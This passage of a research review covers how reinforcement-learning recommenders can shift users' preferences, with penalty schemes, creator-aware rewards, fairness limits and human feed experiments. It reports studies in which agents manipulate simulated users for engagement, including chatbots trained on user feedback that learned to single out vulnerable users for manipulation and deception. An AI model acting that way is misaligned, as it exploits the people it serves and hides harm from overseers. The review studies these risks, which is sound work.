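Preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues forecast them from users' choices. They assume that the chance a user picks an item from a list rises exponentially with how well it matches the user's current preferences. A neural network takes a user's past lists and choices and estimates their preferences at the next step. It is trained so that these estimates, combined with the assumption about how users choose, predict what people actually chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers generate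 a list with it, sample a simulated choice, add both to the user's history, and repeat. The network's estimates were close to those of a benchmark that was given the true rules of preference change.

The harder problem is deciding which changes are suspicious. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" and treat any large departure from them as a warning sign, without trying to define good changes. One is no change from the user's starting preferences. The other is the change the user would undergo with a feed of random items, which the paper calls a natural preference shift.

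The penalized reward then adds three equally weighted values for each item the user picks: its value under the user's current preferences, which is ordinary engagement, its value under their starting preferences, and its value under the preferences a random feed would have produced. An agent that shifts a user from gardening to gambling clips still earns the engagement value but loses the other two.

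Each simulated user's preferences are represented by a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. At each step, users shift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy more easily, a rule adapted from economics. Users choose less randomly at two other places on the circle, so an agent can get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table gives totals per user.

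| Agent | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Greedy, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty for preference shift, planning produced the worst of the four agents. The long-horizon agent earned 31% more engagement than the greedy one by shifting users' preferences so far that the items they ended up choosing had no net value by their original preferences. The greedy agent pushed users the same way, but less. With the penalty, planning produced the best agent, which stayed closest to both safe shifts.

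As expected, the penalized planner has the highest sum, because it was optimizing that sum. But the penalty reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. Engagement ended up lower than the greedy agent's with no penalty, so a company that cared only about engagement would choose the unpenalized greedy agent over the penalized planner.

The agents in the table learned from the true simulated users. When the researchers trained the long-horizon agents on the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. The network ranked the two agents correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized agent's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made this manipulative agent look much safer than it was.

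A penalty of this kind is also weak in the habit example. Judged by the user's starting tastes, a feed of only A is worth 0.5 per step and alternating is worth 0.55. Adding these values to engagement with equal weight gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the all-A feed and 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1 for alternating, so a patient agent still shows only A. The starting tastes would need more than seven times the weight of engagement to change that. The penalty is good at stopping an agent from moving people towards things they used to dislike, but a filter bubble can also form around something they already liked fairly well.

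### How strong the effect has to be

The obvious objection to both studies is that the researchers assumed preferences change in a way an agent can exploit, and the agent then exploited it. The exit rules in the CIRS and LERL tests face a similar objection. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack it.

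In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that such rules should come from psychology, and they criticize Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether theirs applies to recommendation. They review effects that can change preferences in opposite directions. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. In one experiment, each repeat of a picture of an invented product raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Under hedonic adaptation, satisfaction drifts back to a baseline. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. A simulation that includes only mere exposure will behave like the habit example, and one in which repetition dulls enjoyment will behave more like the satiation example. The experiments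 used short exposures, so they provide little evidence about months of use.

A long enough horizon can make even a tiny effect on users worth exploiting, provided the agent can detect it. In a rough calculation based on the tampering experiment, showing the "strong left" user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If that post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on each of the 29 remaining left-wing posts by p, it gains 29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) expected clicks. The gain exceeds the loss if p is above about 1.026, a rise of 2.6% per post. Over 300 posts, a rise of only 0.25% would be enough. To detect a rise that small, the agent would have to estimate a click rate of 0.4 to within about 0.001, which takes roughly a quarter of a million observations. A large platform has that many.

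This calculation assumes that the change lasts. If the effect fades by 10% with every post, its total benefit never exceeds that of ten posts at full strength, and the trade needs a rise of 7.5% no matter how far ahead the agent looks. So the duration of a shift in preferences matters more than its initial size.

Users may also resist this influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and ignore some recommendations to limit the drift. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct effect on these users' opinions in the long run. The simulated users in the tampering experiment cannot resist in this way.

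### Tests with language models and real people

Newer studies simulate users with a language model instead of handwritten rules. *SimUSER* (2025) tested 50 such users on a film site that recommended only action and horror, and had them rate 500 randomly selected films as they browsed. They tended to rate action and horror films higher, particularly after browsing more than 20 pages, and films from very different genres lower.

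This looks like mere exposure, but a simpler explanation is that a language model that has just processed many pages of action and horror may infer that the character it is playing likes them. So even though nobody wrote a formula for the change, it may not reflect anything resembling human taste.

Results also depend on how the simulated user is designed. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* gives each simulated user a fixed profile, based on a real person's history, and a second profile that changes with what the user sees. The designers choose how strongly the fixed profile limits change, so the amount of drift depends partly on that choice. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), researchers switched simulated users from low to high activity without changing their preferences. The users then accepted more items that did not suit them in order to keep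 browsing. Someone who saw only the clicks could mistake this for a change in preferences.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language-model chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. Like the tampering agent, they learned to profile users first and exploit them afterwards. The users were still simulated, but the setting was far less artificial than one with three sources of posts.

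This kind of targeting would be hard to detect in an average across users. In the largest test with real people, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) found no measurable difference in political attitudes between users of an Indian video app who had a personalized feed and those who had random posts. The survey was precise enough to rule out an average difference of five percentage points. But if personalization had completely reversed the views of 2% of users and left the rest unchanged, the average would have moved by at most two points.

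Behaviour that persists after a change to the feed does not prove that users' preferences have shifted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform in which engagement stayed higher after a campaign for social good. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, so the people may have changed less than their feeds did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the YouTube REINFORCE tests did not measure preference shift.

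To detect tampering on a real platform, researchers would have to randomly assign users to recommenders with different planning horizons, then show all users the same neutral selection of items for a while and compare what the groups choose. None of the live tests described so far did this.

### Greedy systems change preferences too

It would be convenient if keeping γ at 0 solved the problem. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show why it may not. In their model, a user's preferences p and an item q are both arrows of length 1, and the user's rating of the item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After each recommendation, the preferences move towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes:

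$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q, \quad \text{rescaled to length } 1$$

Suppose cooking and gardening are at right angles, and a user's preferences lie 40 degrees from cooking and 50 from gardening. The user rates cooking at 0.77 and gardening at 0.64, so a greedy recommender shows cooking. With η = 0.1, the cooking rating rises to 0.99 and the gardening rating falls to 0.12 after twenty cooking videos. This happens even though the recommender does no planning and the user could not have grown bored with gardening videos, having seen none.

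Some of that drop comes from the rescaling, which forces the user to like gardening less as they come to like cooking more. Real people can grow fonder of both. But the drift towards cooking does not depend on the rescaling. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommender keeps repeating an item the user likes even slightly, the user's preferences converge on it. Ratings quickly approach the maximum whichever such item is repeated, so optimizing for the long term adds almost nothing. When each user gets the item nearest their tastes, users who start with different tastes but share a nearest item end up alike, which the paper calls mode collapse.

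Variety can prevent this. Suppose the catalogue also has two videos that combine the subjects, one 20 degrees to the cooking side of the user's preferences and one 20 degrees to the gardening side. If the recommender picks between them with equal probability, their effects cancel out and the user's preferences stay near where they started, while the user rates both videos at about 0.94. Dean and Morgenstern give a method for finding such mixtures. It requires a catalogue with suitable items on all sides of the user's preferences, users who become less impressionable over time, and a good estimate of their original preferences.

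A short horizon is sometimes worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use clickbait as an example. It earns more clicks now but makes users lose faith in the recommendations, so a greedy agent always shows it, while an agent that looks further ahead does not. A longer horizon is worse in another of their examples, where an agent can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. The first exposure has a reward of −100 because Bob hates it, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure has a reward of +100. A greedy agent therefore doesn't show him the theories, but an agent that looks three or more steps ahead does.

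Their analysis reconciles the two cases. A longer horizon lets the agent attempt slower kinds of influence and gives it more time to make up for the initial loss of reward, but it also makes the agent take later damage into account. They prove, for a simple class of cases with a permanent change, that an agent with a long enough horizon will always bring about the change if people yield a higher average reward after it than before. Users are protected from clickbait because the damage eventually lowers the reward, but Bob has no comparable protection because he is delighted as a believer.

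### Which changes count as natural

A penalty on preference shift needs a standard for acceptable change, and a random feed is an odd choice because it also shifts preferences. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, it shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. It is also not what people would choose for themselves, since total time on the app fell by 35% among the users to whom Kalra gave random posts. Carroll and colleagues present it as a rough approximation to having no recommender at all.

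Optimizing for a person's starting preferences also causes problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he opens his account, the agent will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one permits a policy only if every version of the person, before or after any change, would rate it at least as highly as leaving them alone. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

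Some apparent changes in preference may be people discovering tastes they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats people as learning their own tastes from what they consume. For example, someone who only sees food and travel together cannot tell which they enjoy, and their choices may waver as if their preferences were changing. Seeing each more often without the other would help them find out. A safe-shift penalty could punish an agent for helping someone learn their tastes in this way.

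In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones, and that the system has to learn which preferences users want to have. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes they didn't, whereas one of the paper's authors dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to acquire the taste. A recommender that made both people like these things more would help only the second. In the habit example, the user would judge a feed of only A differently before and after their tastes changed, but they could say at the start whether they would like to become a devoted fan of A.

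Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation that is likely to change someone, as film classification warns viewers in advance. This seems the most promising answer to what to penalize, though it is hard to put into practice. People watch too many short videos to be asked about each one, so the system would have to ask about whole topics, and it would need to predict the change well enough to ask about it. Clicks are a poor substitute for asking. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes immediate wants from goals, identity and values, but a click on a guilty pleasure looks the same as any other click.

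Ashton and Franklin also raise the risk that an agent rewarded only for changes people endorse could try to alter what they endorse. They regard such higher-level preferences as more stable than ordinary ones, but no one knows how easily a recommender could change them.

### Does a diversity reward remove the incentive?

In the habit example, a bonus c for switching topic can keep a patient agent from showing only A. Repeating the earlier calculation with the bonus included, the agent alternates if

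$$c > 0.4\gamma - \frac{0.1}{1+\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 0.31 to outweigh the gain from creating a habit. The bonus of 0.11 that made the greedy agent alternate in the satiation example would have no effect here. If the user already has the habit, the bonus has to exceed 0.35 to make the agent break it. Even a large enough bonus does not remove the gain from creating a habit, and a designer who does not know the size of that gain cannot know how large a bonus to set.

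The bonus can also reward a recommender for changing users' preferences in a different way. Curmei and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated users who come to like whatever they see. When users' preferences are fixed, a recommender achieves the best possible trade-off between ratings and entropy by choosing items at random, with better-rated items more likely. The researchers modified this recommender to show only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. The modified version leads users around the space of topics, so that they like each topic by the time the recommender shows it. It does worse than the original when preferences are fixed, but achieves both higher ratings and higher entropy when they can change.

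By the usual measures this recommender is the better system, but it gets its variety by constantly changing people's tastes. Curmei and colleagues designed it by hand, and no agent in their study learned the strategy. But a reward for both engagement and diversity would give an agent with a long horizon an incentive to learn it. With diversity added to the reward, the agent would be rewarded for producing users whose tastes never settle, rather than users with a single strong habit.

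Even a reward with a benign social purpose can give the agent an incentive to change users' opinions. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed up the tampering experiment by rewarding some agents for polarizing simulated users and others for depolarizing them. Depolarization may be the more attractive aim, but an operator who pursued it secretly would still be manipulating people.

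A diversity reward works best if people respond to variety as they do in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where the right mixture keeps their preferences stable. If they respond as Kasirzadeh and Evans assume, the same reward encourages the agent to polarize them. Showing one opposing post in a run of left-wing posts loses the agent 0.3 expected clicks but earns it the switching bonus twice, once for switching to that post and once for switching back. A bonus of 0.15 per switch would therefore fully offset the clicks lost by polarizing the user.

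## Exposure across a whole platform: isolated communities and creators

The agents described so far choose for one user at a time, and the studies evaluate them by that user's clicks, boredom or changing tastes. On a real platform, one person's feed also affects what other people can see, because the recommender learns from everyone's clicks and a creator whose videos reach nobody may stop making them, even if some users would have loved the next one.

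In simulations, reinforcement learning agents have linked groups of users who had few items in common, kept more creators on a platform and moved exposure away from popular items. However, a platform can gain links and creators while each person's feed stays just as narrow. Whether an agent keeps creators on the platform depends on how creators respond to attention, which the simulations assume rather than measure.

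### Linking isolated communities

*Breaking Filter Bubble* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) represents a platform as a graph. Users and items are nodes, and an edge joins a user to each item they have interacted with. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into communities, clusters with many edges inside and few leading out. Li and colleagues regard each community as a bubble because its users interact mainly with the items inside it.

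They applied this to two public datasets, Gowalla and Yelp2018, and found several communities in each. In Gowalla, edges between communities were far sparser than edges within them. This alone does not show that a recommender caused the separation, so they also simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and its users. The simulation produced filter bubbles without intervention.

The method keeps the ordinary recommender and adds a few extra exposures. A graph neural network represents each user and item as a list of numbers that reflects its neighbours in the graph. A reinforcement learning agent uses these lists to choose connections between communities, so that some users see an item from outside their own community. On both datasets, the agent reduced the number or size of isolated communities, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before or better.

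A link between communities can affect more people than a diversity bonus for one user does. If someone in a cooking community responds well to a gardening video, the recommender can learn from that response and suggest the video to other people who like cooking.

*Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* reports that on Gowalla, on average, 78% of the items in a user's history belonged to the user's own community, compared with 90% of the top 20 recommendations. Among interactions held back for testing, 81% were also inside the community. The recommenders therefore increased the separation by about nine percentage points relative to the held-back interactions, but most of it was already present in users' own choices. For users who mostly chose items from other communities, the recommendations contained fewer items from their own community than their history did.

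The same study reduced the separation without reinforcement learning. It trained recommenders so that another network could not easily predict which community a user or item belonged to. With one recommender on Amazon book data, the share of recommendations from the user's own community fell from 81% to 74%, while recall rose from 4.2% to 4.5%. A simple re-ranking step that penalized over-represented communities also reduced the share to 74%, with almost no change in recall. A reinforcement learner needs to outperform this simpler method to justify its extra complexity.

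### Does a link bring unfamiliar ideas?

The datasets make it hard to interpret the links as exposure to new ideas. Gowalla was an app for checking in at places, and Yelp2018 contains reviews of local businesses. People mostly visit places near where they live, so many of the communities are probably cities or regions. Someone in Austin who never visits a café in Stockholm is not in an information bubble, and a recommendation for that café would be of little use.

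The problem would remain with videos or news. A community is a set of people and items that are closely connected in the data, regardless of what the items are about. Two communities might watch the same kind of football clip in different languages, so a link between them would add only a new language. People who argue about politics might all read the same articles and so belong to one community, even though those articles expose them to opposing views.

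The number of communities is also a fragile measure. *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the Louvain method, a common way of finding communities, and reports that their number and quality depend heavily on how dense the graph is. Before the researchers filtered their data, over half the communities contained a single item.

The Louvain method favours merging two communities when more edges run between them than expected by chance. It found 18 communities in Gowalla. If they were all the same size, 1/18 of a community's edges, or 5.6%, would go to any particular other community by chance. Suppose 78% of each community's edges stay inside it and the other 22% spread evenly over the remaining 17, or 1.3% each. If extra exposures raised the share between two communities to 6%, the method would favour merging them. The count would fall from 18 to 17, although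 people in both groups would still have nearly three quarters of their interactions inside their old community.

Platform-wide figures can also miss the people who most need help. In *Reducing the filter bubble effect on Twitter by considering communities for recommendations*, Grossetti, du Mouza and Travers found that filter bubbles affected up to 10% of users. An agent could merge two large communities without changing what any of those users see.

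A measure based on content would be more informative. Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning*, also train an agent to change the edges of a recommendation graph, but score the graph by how much it exposes users to radical content. This score comes closer to measuring a harm people care about, although someone has to decide which content is radical.

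A graph of users and items also doesn't show who users talk to. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that diversifying each person's recommendations may have little effect on polarization if users interact mainly with like-minded peers.

### One click now for a second supplier

Creators give a platform a separate reason to widen exposure. Suppose a platform has ten users and one established cooking creator. A new creator joins and will leave permanently unless the platform shows their work to someone this week. Showing the newcomer's video to one user loses the platform one click, because that user would have clicked on the established creator's video but will ignore the newcomer's.

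If the newcomer stays, some of their later videos will suit people better than anything the established creator makes. Say this is worth 0.02 extra clicks per user per week, or 0.2 across all ten users. The total later gain is then 0.2γ/(1 − γ), so the trade is worth making if

$$\frac{0.2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

At γ = 0.9, the platform gains 1.8 clicks for the one it gives up.

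An agent that plans ahead for each user separately still gets this wrong. It counts only the later clicks of the user who sees the video, which are worth 0.02γ/(1 − γ), or 0.18 at γ = 0.9, so it shows the established creator and the newcomer leaves. It would show the newcomer's video only with γ above 0.98, because nine tenths of the benefit goes to other users.

The trade is also worthwhile only if the newcomer eventually stays without continued support. If the platform had to give up 1 click every week to keep them, it would gain only 0.2 clicks a week in return, a net loss at any discount factor.

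### Adding creators to the reward

One solution is to reward the agent directly for its effect on creators. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, built such an agent, called EcoAgent, and tested it in simulation. Its reward for a recommendation is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\, Q_{\text{user}} + \lambda \left[ Q_{\text{creator}}(\text{shown}) - Q_{\text{creator}}(\text{not shown}) \right]$$

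Q_user is the user's discounted future satisfaction. The bracketed term, which the paper calls the uplift, is how much this recommendation changes the creator's discounted future satisfaction. The weight λ runs from 0, when the agent considers only users, to 1, when it considers only creators.

When the agent shows a creator, it can't observe what would have happened to that creator otherwise. A neural network therefore predicts both values, with and without the recommendation, from the creator's history of recommendations and user responses. Like YouTube's recommender, the agent is trained with REINFORCE.

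The reward includes only the creator whose item the agent picked, which keeps the calculation manageable on a platform with many creators. Zhan and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as adding up the satisfaction of all creators, provided that creators who are not picked do not care who was. That assumption may fail if creators compare themselves with rivals.

In the newcomer example, suppose keeping the newcomer counts as an uplift of 1. An agent that counts only one user's clicks loses 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 by showing the newcomer. It therefore shows the newcomer if λ × 1 > (1 − λ) × 0.82, which requires λ above 0.45.

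Each simulation started with 50 users and ten creators with 20 items each, and ran for 20 steps with γ = 0.99. A creator's satisfaction rose with recommendations and good responses, and fell if neither came. Satisfied creators made more items. Those whose satisfaction dropped below a threshold left, and no new creators joined.

In the main test, a creator's satisfaction grew logarithmically with the number of recommendations received, so each extra recommendation added less than the one before. If the logarithm is natural, the second recommendation adds 0.69 and the 101st adds 0.01. The agent therefore gets about 70 times as much creator reward for showing a creator with one earlier recommendation as for showing a creator with 100.

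Under this assumption, agents with a high λ kept more creators on the platform and made them more satisfied. For λ up to about 0.6, users lost little, and at some values they were better off than when the agent considered only users. This is consistent with the newcomer example, since the user-only agent ignores a creator's value to everyone else, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. At higher values of λ, users were noticeably less satisfied, but still more satisfied than with random recommendations.

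The benefit disappeared when Zhan and colleagues made satisfaction rise by the same amount with every recommendation. Recommending a struggling creator then added no more satisfaction than recommending any other, and λ made little difference to creators' total satisfaction. They then set up two groups of creators, one of which gained satisfaction faster than the other. The agent recommended the faster group more, so total satisfaction rose, but fewer creators remained than under the user-only agent.

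*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) reached a related conclusion mathematically. A greedy policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the effects of having more viewers and providers are linear and the same for every group of providers. Otherwise, it may be suboptimal because it ignores how its choices change who takes part.

How real creators respond to attention therefore matters a great deal. In Google's live test, creators produced more discoverable videos when the platform reserved slots for new content. This suggests that exposure helps them, but the test does not show how their response changes with the amount of exposure.

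Zhan and colleagues suggest changing the reward to a recommendation's effect on the probability that a creator stays, which would address the fall in numbers directly. Departures are rare and often come late, so this effect may be hard to learn. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* deals with a similar problem at Kuaishou by using common events, such as clicks and follows, to help predict rare gifts. An agent could perhaps use changes in how often a creator uploads to help predict departures.

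### A limit on exposure for popular items

EcoAgent's users must choose λ, and the right value depends on how creators behave. Fairness-constrained policy optimization (FCPO), introduced in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021), instead limits how much exposure popular items may get and trains an agent to get as many clicks as possible within that limit.

They argue that a limit has to keep up with changes in popularity. Suppose items A and B are popular, C and D are not, and a recommender must show one item from each pair in each round. If D attracts more clicks than C, the recommender will always choose D. After 100 rounds, D has had 100 exposures, A and B have had about 50 each, and C has had none. The two groups have received equal exposure, but D is now the most exposed item. FCPO therefore updates the groups as exposure changes. The top 20% of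 items by exposure form the popular group, so D would soon join it.

The agent has a reward and a cost. The reward is the number of recommended items that get a positive response, and the cost C is the number that belong to the popular group. If each list has K items and α′ is the largest share that may be popular, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C_t\right] \le \alpha' K \sum_t \gamma_c^t$$

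where γ_c is a separate discount factor for costs. One network estimates future rewards and another estimates future costs. At each update, the method looks for the change to the policy that most increases reward, while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.

For example, if an agent shows one item at a time in a long session, with α′ = 0.4 and γ_c = 0.9, its discounted cost may not exceed 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the current policy has a cost of 6, the next update has to reduce it, even if this loses clicks. If the cost is 3, the agent can show more popular items.

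Because the limit applies to a discounted total, an agent could meet it while showing mostly popular items, as long as they came late in the session. In a session of 100 steps, it could show nine less popular items and then 91 popular ones. The discounted total would be about 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9, which is within the limit. The published results show no sign of this, since the popular share under the strictest limit was about the same in short and long lists.

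Ge and colleagues tested FCPO on two MovieLens datasets. The table shows results for 20 recommendations. MF is a standard rating predictor, and the re-ranked version adjusts its lists to give the two groups fairer exposure. A higher Gini index means less equal exposure.

| Data | Method | Popular share allowed | Popular share shown | Recall | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ratings | MF | no limit | 99.9% | 7.4% | 0.970 |
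| 100,000 ratings | MF, re-ranked | – | 91% | 4.2% | 0.830 |
| 100,000 ratings | FCPO | 100% | 86% | 14.5% | 0.968 |
| 100,000 ratings | FCPO | 80% | 66% | 10.4% | 0.948 |
| 100,000 ratings | FCPO | 40% | 37% | 3.3% | 0.732 |
| 1 million ratings | MF | no limit | 99.8% | 4.7% | 0.987 |
| 1 million ratings | MF, re-ranked | – | 98.7% | 3.2% | 0.913 |
| 1 million ratings | FCPO | 100% | 92% | 8.0% | 0.993 |
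| 1 million ratings | FCPO | 80% | 71% | 6.4% | 0.974 |
| 1 million ratings | FCPO | 40% | 61% | 3.7% | 0.877 |

FCPO was most accurate when the allowed share was 100%, which is practically no limit. Its high recall in that setting therefore comes from the underlying agent rather than the limit. On the smaller dataset, recall fell by about two thirds when the allowed share was cut from 80% to 40%. With the 80% limit, though, FCPO was still more accurate than MF on both datasets and showed far fewer popular films.

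On the larger dataset, 61% of the films the agent showed were popular, exceeding the 40% limit. Popular films make up only 20% of the catalogue, so even 40% would overrepresent them.

Giving popular items a smaller share of recommendations also did not guarantee wide exposure. With the 80% limit on the larger dataset, 29% of recommendations went to less popular films, but the Gini index was still 0.974, so a few films received most of the exposure. The re-ranked lists were almost entirely popular films but had a lower Gini index.

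Updating the groups should eventually move exposure to other films. Ge and colleagues tested this over 400 recommendations, updating the re-ranking method's groups only after every 100. FCPO ended with a much lower popular share and Gini index and was more accurate, though its results fluctuated more. The test favoured FCPO because the re-ranking method could choose only from MF's top 200 films, which were mostly popular. Ge and colleagues did not settle whether the fairness gap would eventually close.

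Films in a dataset don't respond to exposure, and fairness to items differs from fairness to the people who make them. When fairness is measured by item, a creator with 500 rarely seen clips counts as 500 disadvantaged items, while one with a single hit counts as one privileged item. Most research on long-term fairness in recommendation has focused on items, according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024). More recent work cited by Xia and colleagues includes HER4IF, an agent that tracks how much each user currently wants popular content while limiting that content's exposure over time.

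### When users and creators adapt too

Zhan and colleagues note that creators could be reinforcement learners whose actions are leaving the platform and choosing what to make. In their simulation, creators follow fixed rules instead, and one rule moves them towards topics that have received good responses. Ten creators could therefore stay on the platform and all end up making dance clips. The study counted the creators who stayed and measured their satisfaction, but it did not measure the range of topics they covered.

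De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, creators and the recommender as three systems that change in response to one another. This lets researchers study effects that a model with a fixed set of users or creators leaves out.

One of their examples concerns who remains on the platform. It starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. The recommender finds something to show to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, whose members are slightly more interested in the content. Anyone who gets no recommendation leaves. A new user takes their place and belongs to each group with a probability equal to that group's current share. If every user goes through this once per round, a share p for the first group becomes, on average,

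$$p_{\text{next}} = p\,(0.9 + 0.1p)$$

The first group's share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. The recommender might still appear to serve its remaining users well, and its logs would contain less and less evidence of what the people who left had wanted. De Pasquale and colleagues favour judging fairness over time, because a one-time correction can wear off as the loop continues.

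Creators also respond deliberately to recommenders. They shift towards formats known to get high engagement, such as sensational or emotionally charged content. Some also pay to influence what the recommender learns. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) studies creators who bid to promote their posts. Each click has immediate value to the creator and also reduces the platform model's uncertainty about the post, which can lead to more unpaid exposure later. The paper looks for a bidding strategy that balances these two benefits within a fixed budget.

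When creators buy exposure for untried posts, they pay for the platform's exploration. If the platform explores too little by itself, creators with money can still get their posts shown this way, while the model lacks data on equally good creators who can't afford it.

It is less clear that wider exposure would help creators earn a living. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of earnings on the membership site Patreon, raises the concern that recommenders add to the advantage of already popular creators. But it leaves open whether recommending more niche content would benefit creators, and calls for longer live tests.

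Spreading exposure evenly can drive creators away. Suppose a platform has 1,000 views a week to distribute among 20 creators, each of whom needs 100 views to carry on. If every creator gets 50 views, exposure is perfectly equal, with a Gini index of 0, and all 20 leave. If ten creators get 100 views each, the Gini index is 0.5, but those ten stay. To keep as many creators as possible, an agent has to give some of them enough views to continue, and select ones who cover different topics.

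## Experiments with people on narrow and varied feeds

Most of the agents described so far depend on rules that researchers wrote about how people react to repetition, neglect or opposing views. Experiments with real people can test those rules, but the ones in this section mostly cannot test the agents, because none compares a reinforcement learner with another recommender. They show that changing a feed changes what people watch, though often by less than it changes what they are shown. Opinions barely moved in sessions of about twenty minutes, but some shifted in a seven-week experiment on X.

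### Slanted and balanced feeds on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines political filter bubbles, in which people see mostly their own side's views. The researchers built a website that looks like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants began with an assigned "seed" video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total.

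In the balanced feed, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted feed, three took the same side and one took the other. The researchers pruned YouTube's own recommendations to fit these ratios, so a fixed rule set the slant and the feed did not learn from anyone's clicks.

Three experiments of this kind recruited 2,583, 2,442 and 2,826 Americans. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again right after. Watching took 23 minutes on average.

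The slanted feed raised the share of own-side videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Random clicking would have raised it by about 12 points. That is less than the 25-point gap between recommending three own-side videos in four and two in four, because the slant follows the last video watched, so one click on an opposing video tilts the next set of recommendations the other way. For a random clicker in the slanted feed, the chance of choosing an own-side video falls from 75% at the first choice to 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three, an average of 62%. This slant is fairly easy to reverse, and a recommender that used months of clicks could make it more persistent.

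The slant also affected how long some people watched. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted feed. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less. The researchers suspect that their moderates leaned somewhat liberal, so the second group disliked the run of videos it was shown. If so, an agent rewarded for watch time would have earned more by narrowing the first group's feed, whereas the exit rules in the CIRS and LERL tests reward variety.

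Attitudes hardly changed. The researchers averaged answers to the policy questions into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The slanted feed had a detectable effect on only two groups, both in the third experiment: conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05.

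A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested the effect of "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that did not, although moderates' attitudes depended on which side's videos they saw.

Twenty-three minutes is a long exposure by the standards of this research. The median in the comparable experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed was 101 seconds. But a shift of 0.01 per session would still have been too small to detect. If people had one such session a day and the shifts lasted, they would add up to 0.3 in a month. If the accumulated shift faded by 10% a day, it would never exceed 0.1. The results are consistent with either case, and with a large effect on a small group of susceptible people. The experiment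 is good evidence against the claim that a slanted feed quickly radicalizes most viewers, but weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

### Seven weeks on X

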